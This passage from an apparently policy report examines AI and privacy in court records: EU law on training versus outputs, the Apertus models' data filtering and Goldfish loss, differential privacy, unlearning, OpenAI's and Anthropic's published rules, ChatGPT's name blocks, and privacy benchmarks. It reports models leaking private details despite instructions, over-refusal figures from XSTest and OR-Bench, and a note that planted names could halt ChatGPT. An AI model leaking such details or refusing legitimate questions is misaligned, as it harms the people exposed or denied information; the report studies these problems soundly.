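One could argue that the law should regulate what AI systems disclose and leave training alone. The harm to Carol Denby comes when the rental agent reads the answer, since nobody learns anything about her during training. A judgment that helps one user understand custody law can also help another embarrass a neighbour, and a developer cannot tell these uses apart before training. It is also easier to block answers about one person who complains than to find every mention of her in trillions of tokens.

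European law partly supports this. *GC and Others* bases a search engine's duty on the link it displays, and the Cologne court extended that approach to training data. The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) applies people's rights to inputs and outputs, but accepts that training must also comply with the GDPR. Even Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that some providers may be able to filter outputs instead of removing data from a trained model.

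The other rulings are harder to reconcile with it. The Latvian driver did not have to prove that an employer had read about the penalty points, because the judges stopped the release before anyone misused the data. Article 10 restricts the processing of criminal data, which includes collecting and storing them as well as publishing them. This weakens the argument a defender of output rules could make, that Latvia was publishing the points, whereas a model whose answers never mention them publishes nothing.

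Output filters work only while the developer controls the system. If the developer releases the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) therefore tells regulators to consider direct access to a model as well as its answers.

A system that depends on requests also favours people who know what to ask for. ND knew that Lexbase had his judgment because he could look himself up. Denby loses a tenancy because of an answer she never sees, so she doesn't know to complain. The CJEU ruled that Sweden could not limit ND to suing over what Lexbase had published about him, and a law that covered only chatbots' answers would leave a similar gap in Denby's protection.

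Output rules make sense for retrieval, because the system finds a record only when someone asks. They are also a reasonable way to handle stray personal details that remain in a large training corpus after filtering. But they are a weak justification for training on a scraped copy of Lexbase, because the developer can recognise such a source in advance, would have trouble showing that it needs the names, and has no official authority to process the convictions. Ordinary news reports of trials are a harder case, because Article 10 also covers the convictions in them, and the CJEU has not yet decided whether a developer may train on such reports.

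## Removing personal data before training

European law gives AI developers several reasons to remove personal data before training, but few publish enough for outsiders to check what they removed. An exception is the team behind Apertus, a family of language models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Anyone can download the models' weights, filtering code and datasets. Filtering matters more when the weights are public, because users can train away a model's refusals. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues explain in *Apertus* (2025) that the team therefore cleaned the data first instead of relying only on later safety training.

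### What the Apertus team removed

The first version of Apertus, released in September 2025, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, mostly from web crawls. The team began by applying website owners' opt-outs, which sites publish in a file called robots.txt that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. Corpus builders who respect these files usually check them only at the time of the crawl, so if a site opts out later, its pages stay in the older crawls. The Apertus team listed the million English and million non-English sites that supplied the most text, and downloaded the robots.txt files it could still reach in January 2025. If a file blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted the blocked content from every crawl back to 2013. It kept sites that had no file. The deletions removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens.

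Software then searched the text for email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaced each with a marker. It did not search for names, phone numbers, street addresses or dates of birth. It also skipped mathematics and code, where ordinary strings often look like personal details.

Finally, the team scored web pages in nine languages for toxicity and dropped the worst 5% in each. The filter was trained to detect "violence and abuse", among other things, so it may have removed some victims' accounts along with the hate speech, though it was not designed to protect privacy. The team skipped this step for English collections already selected for educational value.

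EPFL's announcement, *Apertus*, states that the team filtered the corpus "to remove personal data", but the filtering covered only three kinds of identifier. A page that gives Dale Whitcomb's name, photograph caption and shoplifting charge contains none of them.

The opt-outs do little for him either, because the site's operator sets them. Mugshot site operators want visitors and have little reason to block crawlers, whereas many newspapers do block them. The filter could therefore delete a newspaper's report that the prosecutor dropped the charge and keep the mugshot page. Copies on other sites also get through. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of opt-outs to an educational web corpus. The share of documents with a long run of text in common with New York Times pages fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, largely because other sites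 had republished the articles.

### Training that limits verbatim recall

The Apertus team also changed the training itself, using a method called Goldfish loss. In ordinary training, the model learns to predict every token in a passage. Goldfish loss skips some of them:

L = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens that are not skipped. Apertus skips about 2% of tokens. It chooses them by applying a formula to the 50 preceding tokens, so identical copies of a passage always have the same gaps. When the model reproduces the passage, it has to guess the token at each gap, and a wrong guess usually makes the rest of its output diverge from the original.

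Researchers planted passages from old books in a model's training data between 1 and 128 times. They then gave the model the preceding text and scored how closely its continuation matched the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. Passages the model had never seen scored 0.178, and those it had seen 128 times scored 0.188. For long passages, even 128 repetitions raised the score by only 0.01.

Randomly skipping tokens is less likely to interrupt a short fact than a long passage. If each token has a 2% chance of being skipped, the chance that a stretch of n tokens has no gap is 0.98ⁿ. That is about 0.004% for 500 tokens, the length used in the test, and 82% for a ten-token accusation. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) also cites research showing that verbatim recall does not necessarily predict what someone can extract by asking questions.

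Goldfish loss also fails when copies differ slightly. A different line break is enough to change which tokens are left out, so the model learns from one copy a token that is left out of another. Of 10,672 planted passages, the models closely reproduced 22, all from works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution, which appear all over the web. Reports of Victor Hale's arrest would also fill in each other's missing tokens, since editors rewrite and reformat them.

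### Court text without names

A developer can avoid much of this work by choosing text that a court has already anonymised. Open Legal Data's *May 2026 Dataset Available* (2026) announced an open collection of 423,941 German court decisions. According to Open Legal Data (2019), the responsible court anonymises each decision before release. Tenants' names, which the Apertus filters would have left in, are therefore missing from this corpus. But the developer depends on each court to anonymise carefully, and German courts have been reluctant to publish their decisions.

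The second version of Apertus, released in July 2026, combines the two approaches. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team kept the personal-data filter and Goldfish loss and added legal text. In the last main stage of training, Swiss case law made up 2.7% of the text-only data, or roughly 6 billion tokens. Swiss courts usually mask the parties' names. The team included a specialised source only if it improved results on tests in its own field without noticeably harming general ability. The report doesn't give figures for how much case law improved results, but the team's decision to include it suggests that court text can teach a model law without naming the litigants.

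### Four kinds of filter on one docket entry

Consider this invented docket entry:

> Tessa Morrow, 12 Alder Street, tel. 555-0142, tmorrow@example.com, seeks a protective order. She states that her husband Neil, a sergeant in the town police, broke her wrist in March. Judge Ann Corliss denies the order.

| Filter | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus's patterns | The email address | Everything else |
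| Patterns that include phone numbers | The email address and phone number | The names, the street address and the sentence about the abuse |
| Name recognition | All three people's names and probably the street | The sergeant's job, the broken wrist and the month |
| Dropping the court's website | The whole entry, including the judge's decision | Copies on other sites |
| A model that judges context | Ideally, whatever identifies Tessa | Ideally, the accusation against a police officer and the ruling |

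Pattern filters are fast enough to run on trillions of tokens, but they work well only for details with a distinctive format. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* tested an improved set of patterns on the Pile. The patterns flagged about 16.4 million email addresses, of which an estimated 12.6 million were real. Of nearly 1.3 million US phone numbers flagged, only about 280,000 were real. One false match was 2147483647, a number common in computer code that begins with a Dallas area code. The phone patterns from *What's In My Big Data?* were almost always wrong in the same test, which is a reason for caution about that project's estimates for other corpora. The test did not measure how many real phone numbers the patterns missed.

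Name recognition uses a trained model to label words as people, places or organisations. In *Automatic Anonymization of Swiss Federal Supreme Court Rulings*, Niklaus, Mamié and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on legal text scored more than 5% higher on F1 than existing models at identifying text to mask. The court also has people check its software's suggestions, which nobody could do for a web crawl. According to *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, even automatic tools of this kind are too slow for whole pretraining corpora. Perfect labelling might still not hide the woman's identity in the Morrow entry, because everyone in a small town may know which sergeant's wife had a broken wrist. The filter would also remove the name of the judge who turned her down.

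Excluding an entire site from the training data is the only method here that reliably removes accusations, and it suits sites made up almost entirely of mugshots or voter records. Excluding a court's own site would also remove its judgments.

A model that reads for context could in principle protect Tessa while keeping the information of public interest about her husband and the judge. Henderson and colleagues tried to learn such choices from immigration decisions, and their results showed how often this can go wrong. A model could also rewrite the entry, for example by replacing the wrist and the month with "injured her". This would make the case harder to recognise but might remove the details that make the complaint credible. Because such a model is expensive to run, a developer might reserve it for court sites and similar sources.

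### How much knowledge a model loses

Honouring opt-outs seems to have little effect on a general model's performance. Fan and colleagues trained pairs of models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with and without the blocked pages. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the one trained without the blocked pages averaged 42.8%. A third model, whose training data also excluded 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6%. The researchers think that smaller sites and republished articles supplied the missing information.

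Some losses did not show up in the averages. The model trained without opted-out data was worse at facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting subtly altered claims. Leaving out major medical publishers also reduced biomedical knowledge. The same may be true of law, where a few specialised sources also hold much of the material, but Fan and colleagues did not test this.

No published experiment appears to have measured how much legal knowledge a model loses when a developer masks names in court filings or drops the filings. Such a study would need to test legal reasoning separately from knowledge of particular people. Lawyers need a model to recognise *Brown v. Board of Education*, but they have almost no need for it to name the tenant in a 2009 deposit case.

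### Duplicates and risky passages

Removing duplicates is one of the easiest ways to reduce memorisation, because repetition is its main cause, according to earlier studies cited in *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025). It would help Whitcomb if mugshot sites copied his page word for word, but less if each site wrote its own summary. It doesn't reduce memorisation of a file that appears only once.

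Developers can also predict which passages a model will memorise and remove them before training. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), researchers ranked passages by predicted risk, removed the top 10% and fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the rest. Memorisation fell by 41% to 50% on two datasets and almost disappeared on three others. Removing a random 10% changed memorisation by at most 7%. The model's accuracy on standard tests changed by no more than 1.7 percentage points.

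This is a good result for removing so little data, at least in fine-tuning. But the method ranks passages by how likely a model is to memorise them, which has little to do with how harmful they could be. For example, it might delete a software licence but keep Tessa Morrow's accusation.

### When removing one person's details exposes another's

Some personal details in a corpus can affect whether a model reveals others. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on text containing email addresses that each appeared exactly once. They saved copies during training and gave each copy 25,000 random prompts to see which addresses it produced.

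The model produced some email addresses only after it had trained on similar ones. For example, a model might not produce Maria Lindqvist's address until it has seen several other addresses that begin with "maria". Up to a third of the memorised addresses followed this pattern. The researchers repeated the relevant training for 177 such addresses, leaving out text that overlapped with the names in them, and the model then produced only 10 of the 177.

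Adding other people's addresses to the training data increased extraction by up to about 7.5 times. Removing some people's addresses and retraining could also expose addresses that the earlier model had not revealed. A company that grants one person's deletion request might therefore increase the risk to someone else without the company or that other person knowing.

This is a reason to check a model again after each deletion, but filtering may still be useful. If adding email addresses makes others easier to extract, removing most of them before training should help even the people whose addresses the filter missed. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* draws that conclusion from the same research. Email addresses are unusually prone to this effect because so many share first names and providers, and nobody appears to have shown that removing one divorce file makes a model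 reveal another.

### Differential privacy

The methods so far depend on recognising what is private or likely to be memorised. Differential privacy avoids this by limiting how much any single document can affect the trained model, whatever it contains. Let D and D′ be two corpora that differ by one document. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

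P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε gives more protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose training without Nora Feld's docket entry has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that generates the claim that she owed $2,140 in rent. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, including the entry can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in a million. If ε is 8, the limit is about 3,000 in a million.

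Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping each example's influence on the weights and adding random noise, which also makes it harder for the model to learn. *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) gives figures for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. A model trained from scratch with an ε of 8 labelled 39.2% of images correctly, compared with at least 86.7% for the best model trained without protection. These are older results for images, so they can't be used to predict how much performance a current language model would lose, but they explain why developers look for a shortcut.

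The usual shortcut is to pretrain on public web data without protection and apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning on sensitive data. With 4 billion web images for pretraining, accuracy rose to 86.8% at an ε of 1. Tramèr and colleagues object to calling the result private. Someone whose details leaked from the pretraining data would learn only that the developer had not chosen to protect those data. Court filings copied from the web would be among the unprotected data.

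Even when it covers the whole corpus, the guarantee applies to one document at a time. If ε is 1 and 20 sites copy Feld's entry, the limit on the copies' combined effect is a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, instead of e, so the guarantee is practically worthless to her. A developer could group all documents about the same person and protect the group, but would first have to identify them.

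### Deletion after training

Unlearning methods try to erase particular data from a finished model without retraining it. Borkar and colleagues treat retraining without the data as the standard for judging these methods, but this is very expensive for a large model. They also cite studies in which unlearning made it easier to tell whether other documents had been in the training data. Erasure can also be incomplete. For example, Nolte and colleagues' edit to GPT-J changed an answer in one wording but not in another.

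The Apertus team first planned to handle deletion requests with a filter that users would run on the model's answers. It does not promise to erase anything from weights it has already released. Under the use policy, quoted in a forum thread titled *Apertus*, each user is an independent controller of any personal data the model produces, and the team promises to regularly provide a file of hashes (coded fingerprints) reflecting people's deletion requests. But the model card, Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, reads "Currently no output filter is provided."

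The card for the new version, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, has the same sentence, but the team now plans to add deletion requests to its data filters and release new weights at least twice a year. It advises users to switch to the new weights every six months. This is more practical than asking every user to run a filter, but nobody can make them switch. The team also trained the new version from the old one instead of starting again, so the new version could retain something the old one learned from a page that the team has since removed. Training on trillions more tokens probably weakens such traces, but Borkar and colleagues saw forgotten email addresses reappear when later training text overlapped with them.

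### Training only on text meant for the public

Brown, Lee and colleagues argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) that none of these methods can guarantee privacy. Filtering relies on private information being easy to define and find, and differential privacy relies on each secret being in its own record. Ordinary communication meets neither condition. In their example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob discusses it with Charlie. Deleting all of Alice's messages would leave Bob's account of the divorce in the data. Similarly, removing everything Carol Denby wrote would leave her husband's affidavit.

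They also think consent cannot solve the problem, since one person's secrets appear in text that many other people wrote. They conclude that developers should train only on text "explicitly intended for fully public use", now and in the future. Tramèr and colleagues note that on the web, a researcher may put a phone number on a paper so that readers can ask about the work, and other people upload information about someone without asking. They suggest curated sources such as Wikipedia, or data that people have agreed to share for training, but leave open whether a model trained only on these would be as useful.

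The rule is clear for some court records. Opinions could stay, because judges write them for the public as well as the parties. Denby wrote her financial statement for a judge and her husband's lawyer, under rules that happened to leave the file open. Excluding the statement would respect the transmission principle she relied on, and the limited evidence suggests that a model would lose little legal knowledge.

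The rule is much harder to apply to a whole web crawl, because the text alone often doesn't reveal intent. Brown and colleagues argue that judging whether sharing is appropriate requires information from outside the conversation. The sentence "he broke my wrist in March" might come from a sealed statement, a message to a sister or a campaign speech. The author's intent can also conflict with the subject's, since the operator of a mugshot site intends its pages for the public but the people pictured may not.

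A developer would have to judge sources instead of sentences, and decide what to do with sources it knows nothing about. That decision can greatly affect how much data remains. Xu and colleagues report that for MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images, keeping only images from sites in the team's robots.txt database would have discarded roughly 96% of the data. Removing only images from sites known to have opted out discarded about 2%. Even the stricter filter would have been looser than Brown and colleagues' rule, because a site's presence in the database does not show that its authors wrote for everyone.

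The rule could also hide wrongdoing. Brown and colleagues include the Panama Papers, leaked records of offshore companies, among their examples of private information that a group held in confidence before its release. A developer following the rule would leave out those records but could keep journalists' articles about them. Most misconduct never gets that much coverage. Suppose eleven women seek protective orders against officers in Neil Morrow's department and Judge Corliss denies them all. A strict reading of the rule excludes the women's statements, because they were written for the court, but keeps the department's press releases, which were written for the public. A model trained on the remaining text would learn the department's account of itself without the women's allegations.

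Retrieval can make up for part of this loss. The Swiss news site Bajour uses a tool based on Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts and compare politicians' statements with their later actions, according to CSCS (2026). A reporter could search a court's protective orders in much the same way, even if the model had not trained on them. That works only if the court keeps the files open and the reporter already suspects something. For other users, a developer could keep the rulings, the judge's name and the officers' jobs in the training data while removing the women's names and addresses, although in a small department an officer's job may be enough to identify his wife.

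## What models should decline to say about named people

Even if a developer removes court filings from a training corpus, a chatbot with web search may find Tessa Morrow's complaint on the court's website. Whether it repeats the complaint depends partly on how the developer trained it to handle questions about named people. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on this. OpenAI's Model Spec relies mostly on rules with worked examples, while Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models mostly describes considerations for the model to weigh.

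### What the two companies publish

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to refuse requests for a person's private or sensitive details, "even if the information is available somewhere online". Under this rule, a detail isn't acceptable to share just because it is already public. The rule is set at "root", the highest level in the Spec, so neither users nor businesses that build products on the model can switch it off. The rule doesn't define private information, except to say that what counts depends partly on context.

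For public figures, the model may give information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. In one example, a user in Toronto wants to contact the mayor. The model should give the mayor's office number but not her personal mobile number, and refusing to give either would also violate the Spec.

In the example closest to a request for a profile, a user asks for the email address, home address, phone number, social security number and credit card details of every employee at a company called Acme. The model should refuse to share the private details and suggest another way to approach the company. It should not collect names from LinkedIn, guess email addresses and test which ones bounce, or look up homes on Chicago's property map. Much of that plan uses publicly available material, so the example covers gathering scattered public facts as well as revealing secrets. But the request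 for card numbers makes this an easy case. A request for only the employees' arrest records would be harder, and the example does not show how the model should respond to one.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents them as a guide for situations that instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in practice. He notes that the description of root rules' purpose now puts more emphasis on the exposure of private personal information and less on physical harm, which he considers a mistake. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach the model little about difficult cases.

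The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec uses the term "contextual integrity", but mainly to protect users. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the Spec's example of a woman who has told the model that she is pregnant. If she later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues, the draft must not reveal the pregnancy. Carol Denby is not the user and told the chatbot nothing, but the same section also covers tool results, including those from web search. Under that section, the model should not mention information merely because it is available, and should consider whether it is outdated, open to misreading or meant for another audience. All three concerns apply to a husband's accusation from 2004.

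Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, has no comparable rule about people whom users ask about. Its few absolute prohibitions concern dangers such as biological weapons. Privacy appears in an unranked list of values that Claude should weigh, along with access to information and the rule of law. Claude should also consider how severe a harm would be and whether the information is already freely available. Because many people send similar messages, the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given request and choosing the best policy for the whole group.

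| Request | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about a public figure | Allowed if generally public and unlikely to cause harm | No specific rule, so Claude weighs access to information against privacy |
| Facts about a private person | Refused if private or sensitive, even if online | No specific rule, though free availability favours answering |
| A profile compiled from the web | Private details refused, with a safer alternative offered | No specific rule, but Claude should consider everyone who might ask, including stalkers |

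A rule like OpenAI's is easier for outsiders to check, but its effect depends heavily on whether a conviction in an open court file counts as "private or sensitive". Anthropic's approach leaves more room to distinguish a police officer from a tenant, but it makes Claude's answers harder to predict. Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

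### Six names that ChatGPT would not write

A blunt way to stop a chatbot from discussing someone is to block it from writing the person's name. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT ended the conversation with an error message when it reached the name "David Mayer" in a reply. They soon found other names with the same effect. Benj Edwards's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Ars Technica, 2024) lists Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

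Developers who used OpenAI's models through its API had no trouble with the names. That suggests the models could write them, and that a separate program was checking ChatGPT's replies and cutting off those that contained them. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and it soon lifted that block.

False accusations probably explain at least two of the other names. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened in 2023 to sue after ChatGPT wrote that he had gone to prison for taking part in a bribery scandal he had in fact helped expose. The same year, ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment allegation against Turley, an American law professor, and cited a newspaper article that did not exist.

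A name block works immediately for someone in Hood's position, and rewording the question doesn't defeat it as long as the answer contains the name. It also stops invented accusations, which removing documents from a training corpus may not do. But a user could still ask about "the mayor" of his shire and get the same false story without his name.

The block also affects everyone who shares the name. A teacher with a pupil called David Faber could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list, because a program that matches characters can't distinguish one David Faber from another.

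A model that cannot name a public figure also cannot fully describe the public record. Turley testified to Congress during Donald Trump's first impeachment, so ChatGPT could not give a full list of the witnesses. Scorza sat on the board of the Garante, the Italian regulator that temporarily blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023. Users therefore could not discuss by name an official who helped regulate the product.

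ChatGPT's blocks on certain names drew attention to the people they covered. Users traded theories about who David Mayer was, and newspapers in several countries ran stories about him. The blocks were also easy to abuse, since anyone who put one of the names in a web page or an image could make ChatGPT stop while reading it.

A narrower filter would block a name only when it appears near certain claims. For Hood, it might block any answer that mentions both him and bribery, but that would also suppress the true story that he exposed bribery. Telling the false claim from the true one requires a system that understands the sentence, which brings back the risk of error that a fixed block avoids.

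### Testing whether models respect a setting

Researchers began testing models directly on contextual integrity in 2023. In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues introduced ConfAIde, a benchmark with four tiers of increasing difficulty:

- The model rates how sensitive kinds of information are, such as a social security number, with no context.
- The model judges short scenarios that also state who receives the information and why.
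- One person tells another a secret, and the model must work out whether the listener should pass it on to a third person.
- The model summarises a meeting or lists its action items for someone who should not learn a secret discussed there, but who needs the other information.

Models agreed with people fairly well in the first tier and much less in the third. GPT-4 revealed the secret in 22% of the third-tier tests and ChatGPT in 93%. In the fourth tier, the figures were 39% and 57%. Both models failed this often even though the researchers had told them to preserve privacy. The models are now obsolete, so the percentages are out of date, but the pattern suggests that a model can rate a medical record as sensitive and still include it in an email.

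*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested that gap with agents, which carry out tasks such as writing messages. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39%, again despite instructions to protect privacy. Models often correctly answered questions about how to behave and then acted differently.

By 2025, researchers were testing assistants that remember their users. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) gave models profiles of invented users, each with more than 100 personal attributes, and set tasks for which only some of those attributes were appropriate. The worst models disclosed up to 69% of the attributes they should have withheld. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disclosed 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran the same prompts five times, the share leaked at least once rose to 25.1%.

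Repeated queries also matter in searches about named people, because a landlord who gets a refusal can ask again. If every attribute had an independent 9.6% chance of leaking in each run, about 40% would have leaked at least once after five runs. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that some attributes leak repeatedly while others are fairly safe. A company that tests a refusal only once could therefore miss many of the details that a persistent user would obtain.

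Training can improve these results. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) had models reason about which information a task required before acting, then rewarded them for including appropriate details and omitting inappropriate ones. About 700 invented examples were enough to substantially reduce improper disclosure without making the models much worse at their tasks, and the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens. Both rewards matter because a model can get a perfect privacy score by saying nothing. *CIMemories* found that just telling models to be careful pushed them towards sharing everything or nothing.

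### What the tests leave out

Yan Shvartzshnaider and Vasisht Duddu argue in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025) that many researchers claim to use contextual integrity without meeting its main requirements. Some tests treat certain information as sensitive in every setting, or leave out parameters such as the transmission principle. A complete test would also assess whether a norm is legitimate, not only whether most people accept it.

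They also warn that many studies neglect the effects of wording and the order of answer choices. *LLM-CI* (2024), their earlier paper with Lacalamita, showed the problem by asking models to judge the same information flows in several wordings. The answers changed with the wording, so the team counted a model as holding a norm only if its answers were consistent. By this standard, a model's answer to a single question about whether a landlord may see a tenant's conviction reveals little about the model's view.

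These benchmarks also leave a gap for public records, because they mostly test whether a model keeps a secret it has been given. Denby's accusation is in a file that anyone may read, and the person asking has no connection with her. A model could pass every test of keeping a user's confidences and still describe her divorce to the rental agent. A suitable benchmark would use one real type of record, such as an eviction judgment, and vary the asker, the subject's role and the age of the case.

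### Measuring wrongful refusal

That benchmark would also need questions that a model should answer. Otherwise, a model that refuses to discuss any court case, even a judge's bribery conviction, would look safest.

No published figure appears to exist for how often models wrongly refuse questions about court or arrest records. The nearest evidence comes from general tests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 harmless prompts of ten kinds, one of which asks for public information that a model might mistake for private. Meta's Llama 2, with its original safety instructions, fully refused 38% of the prompts. That figure covers all ten kinds, including harmless questions about "killing" a computer program, and comes from an old and unusually cautious model.

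*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), a much larger set of harmless prompts that seem risky, includes a privacy category. Among the models tested, those that rejected more harmful requests generally rejected more harmless ones too. This is a reason to suspect that stronger privacy training will block some legitimate questions about public records, but it doesn't show how many.

Doe's lawyers say that three other chatbots withheld victims' details that Google's AI Mode gave out. Their comparison also didn't test whether the chatbots would still answer questions about Epstein's powerful associates. A company could measure both how well a model protects private people and whether it still answers questions about powerful ones by pairing each private person in a test with an official who has a similar record, and reporting the two refusal rates separately.

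### "Has this person been convicted?"

The right answer to a question can depend on who asks it and whom it is about. The people in the following cases are invented, except for Rosa Parks and others the report has already discussed.

**A reporter asks about a police officer.** Leila Haddad wants to know whether Sergeant Neil Morrow has a conviction. If a court has convicted him of assault, the model should say so, name the court, link to the record and mention any appeal. The public has an interest in whether an officer with the power to arrest people has committed a violent crime. The model should not report Tessa's allegation as a conviction, since the judge denied her request for a protective order. It should also leave out her medical details, which the question doesn't require. Haddad's job adds little to the case for answering, because any town resident has much the same interest.

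Suppose a landlord asks a model whether a tenant, Dale Whitcomb, has a conviction. The model should decline to look up any private tenant, including Whitcomb, who has none. If it answered only for tenants with clean records, a refusal would hint at a conviction, just as a selective refusal could identify one of Epstein's victims. A "no" could also be wrong, since many court records are not online. The model should suggest a tenant-screening company instead. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers that company's reports, so Whitcomb would have a chance to correct a mistake.

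**A stranger asks about a crime victim.** Irene Voss testified against the man who trafficked her. A model that searches for a conviction may find his trial and reply that Voss was only the victim, which reveals what she would most like to keep private. She may also have a conviction, because police sometimes arrest trafficking victims for prostitution. Many American states let victims clear these convictions. The model should give the stranger the same answer it gave the landlord, without mentioning the trial.

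**Someone asks about himself.** A user says he is Dale Whitcomb and asks what his record shows. He has a better claim to the answer than anyone else, but the model can't verify who he is, and his former partner could type the same sentence. The model can explain how to request an official copy. In the United States, people can get their own FBI record by submitting fingerprints, which are stronger proof of identity than a typed claim. He can then paste the document into the conversation and ask what it means. The Model Spec generally allows models to transform private information that users supply themselves, such as by turning an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers.

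Refusing to answer people's questions about themselves can also keep them from finding errors. Holmen and Bernklau discovered false accusations by asking chatbots who they were. A developer could verify people's identities through a separate process and then show them what its products generate about them, which would help them find errors without giving strangers the same information.

A Montgomery court convicted Rosa Parks in December 1955 after she refused to give up her bus seat, and fined her $10 plus costs. If a historian asked about her, a model that treated all convictions as private would withhold one of the best-known facts of the civil rights movement. The answer is harder if the historian asks about an ordinary person convicted of drug possession in 1994, because that person is probably alive. For research on sentencing, the model could summarise the cases without naming the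 defendants.

Some facts that should affect these answers are much easier to verify than others:

| Fact | Effect on the answer | Can the model check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The subject holds public power | Favours answering, especially if the offence bears on the job | Often, from official pages or news reports |
| The conviction is final and still stands | Without this, a flat "yes" would mislead | Partly, but expungement can remove the page that shows the change |
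| The record belongs to this person and not a namesake | Necessary for any answer | Sometimes, but public files often omit full birth dates |
| The subject is dead | Removes much of the privacy concern | Usually for famous people, less reliably for others |
| The asker is a reporter, or is the subject | May justify fuller access | Not from a message, though a product could verify identity at sign-up |
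| The asker has a legitimate purpose | May favour answering | No |

A model can, however, give weight to a stated purpose that counts against the user. A user has little reason to invent a plan to find and frighten a witness, but someone who has such a plan has good reason to claim to be a journalist. Similarly, under the Model Spec's approach to illicit requests, a model should refuse when a user reveals a harmful purpose but should not question users about their motives as a test. For convictions, the subject's role should therefore usually matter more than anything the asker claims.

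A service for journalists could check credentials, as English courts do before releasing fuller hearing lists. Under OpenAI's root rule, the business running it still could not permit the model to disclose information that counts as private or sensitive. Anthropic's constitution is more flexible because a business can give Claude context that makes a request more plausible, but the protection then depends partly on how carefully that business checks its users.

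### The record is one search away

The best objection to refusal is that the information is often available elsewhere. A landlord who gets no answer from a chatbot can open the county court's website, and a large property company can pay for a background check on every applicant. Refusal most hurts people without the money or experience to search for themselves, such as a tenant who wants to know whether a prospective landlord has been convicted of assaulting previous tenants. An AI company would be making lawful information harder for them to find without offering a hearing or an appeal.

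Refusal could also protect powerful people. A contractor who wins public money, or the owner of a chain of care homes, may be unknown outside the industry, so a model may treat them as a private person. Reporters often begin investigating such people before anyone has written about them. If models discuss only misconduct that newspapers have already covered, they will be of little use at this early stage, when scrutiny is most needed. A woman worried about a new partner has an even more urgent reason to ask. In England and Wales, the police can tell her about his violent past under a scheme known as Clare's Law, but many other places have nothing similar.

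These are strong reasons not to treat every conviction as secret, but they don't justify having a chatbot compile a dossier on anyone a user names. The Supreme Court recognised in 1989 that a rap sheet reveals more than the scattered entries the FBI compiled it from. A chatbot can compile similar records for anyone, and add an obituary, a voter record and an old forum post. One search may find a docket, but a violent former husband can learn from the combined account where his ex-wife lives, who her relatives are and which church she attends.

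Ease of use also changes how many people ask and how much they read. Few landlords would spend an afternoon reading forty pages like Denby's for each applicant, but an agent could check 200 applicants overnight and summarize each in one sentence. The re-identification experiments showed a similar drop in cost, with agents working for a few dollars a profile. A landlord who opens the court's website at least has a chance to see Denby's reply and the settlement alongside her husband's accusation.

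This argument is a stronger reason for declining to compile or summarise records than for concealing that they exist. When asked about a private person, a chatbot can explain how to search the court's website without confirming whether that person appears there. A tenant can then look for judgments against a landlord, and the woman worried about her partner can learn about protective services as well as court records. Having to search for themselves will sometimes stop people with good reasons, so a developer should require it only when the subject is a private person. It should not apply to a landlord's housing violations or a contractor's conviction for defrauding a city, because those offences bear directly on business conduct that the public needs to judge.
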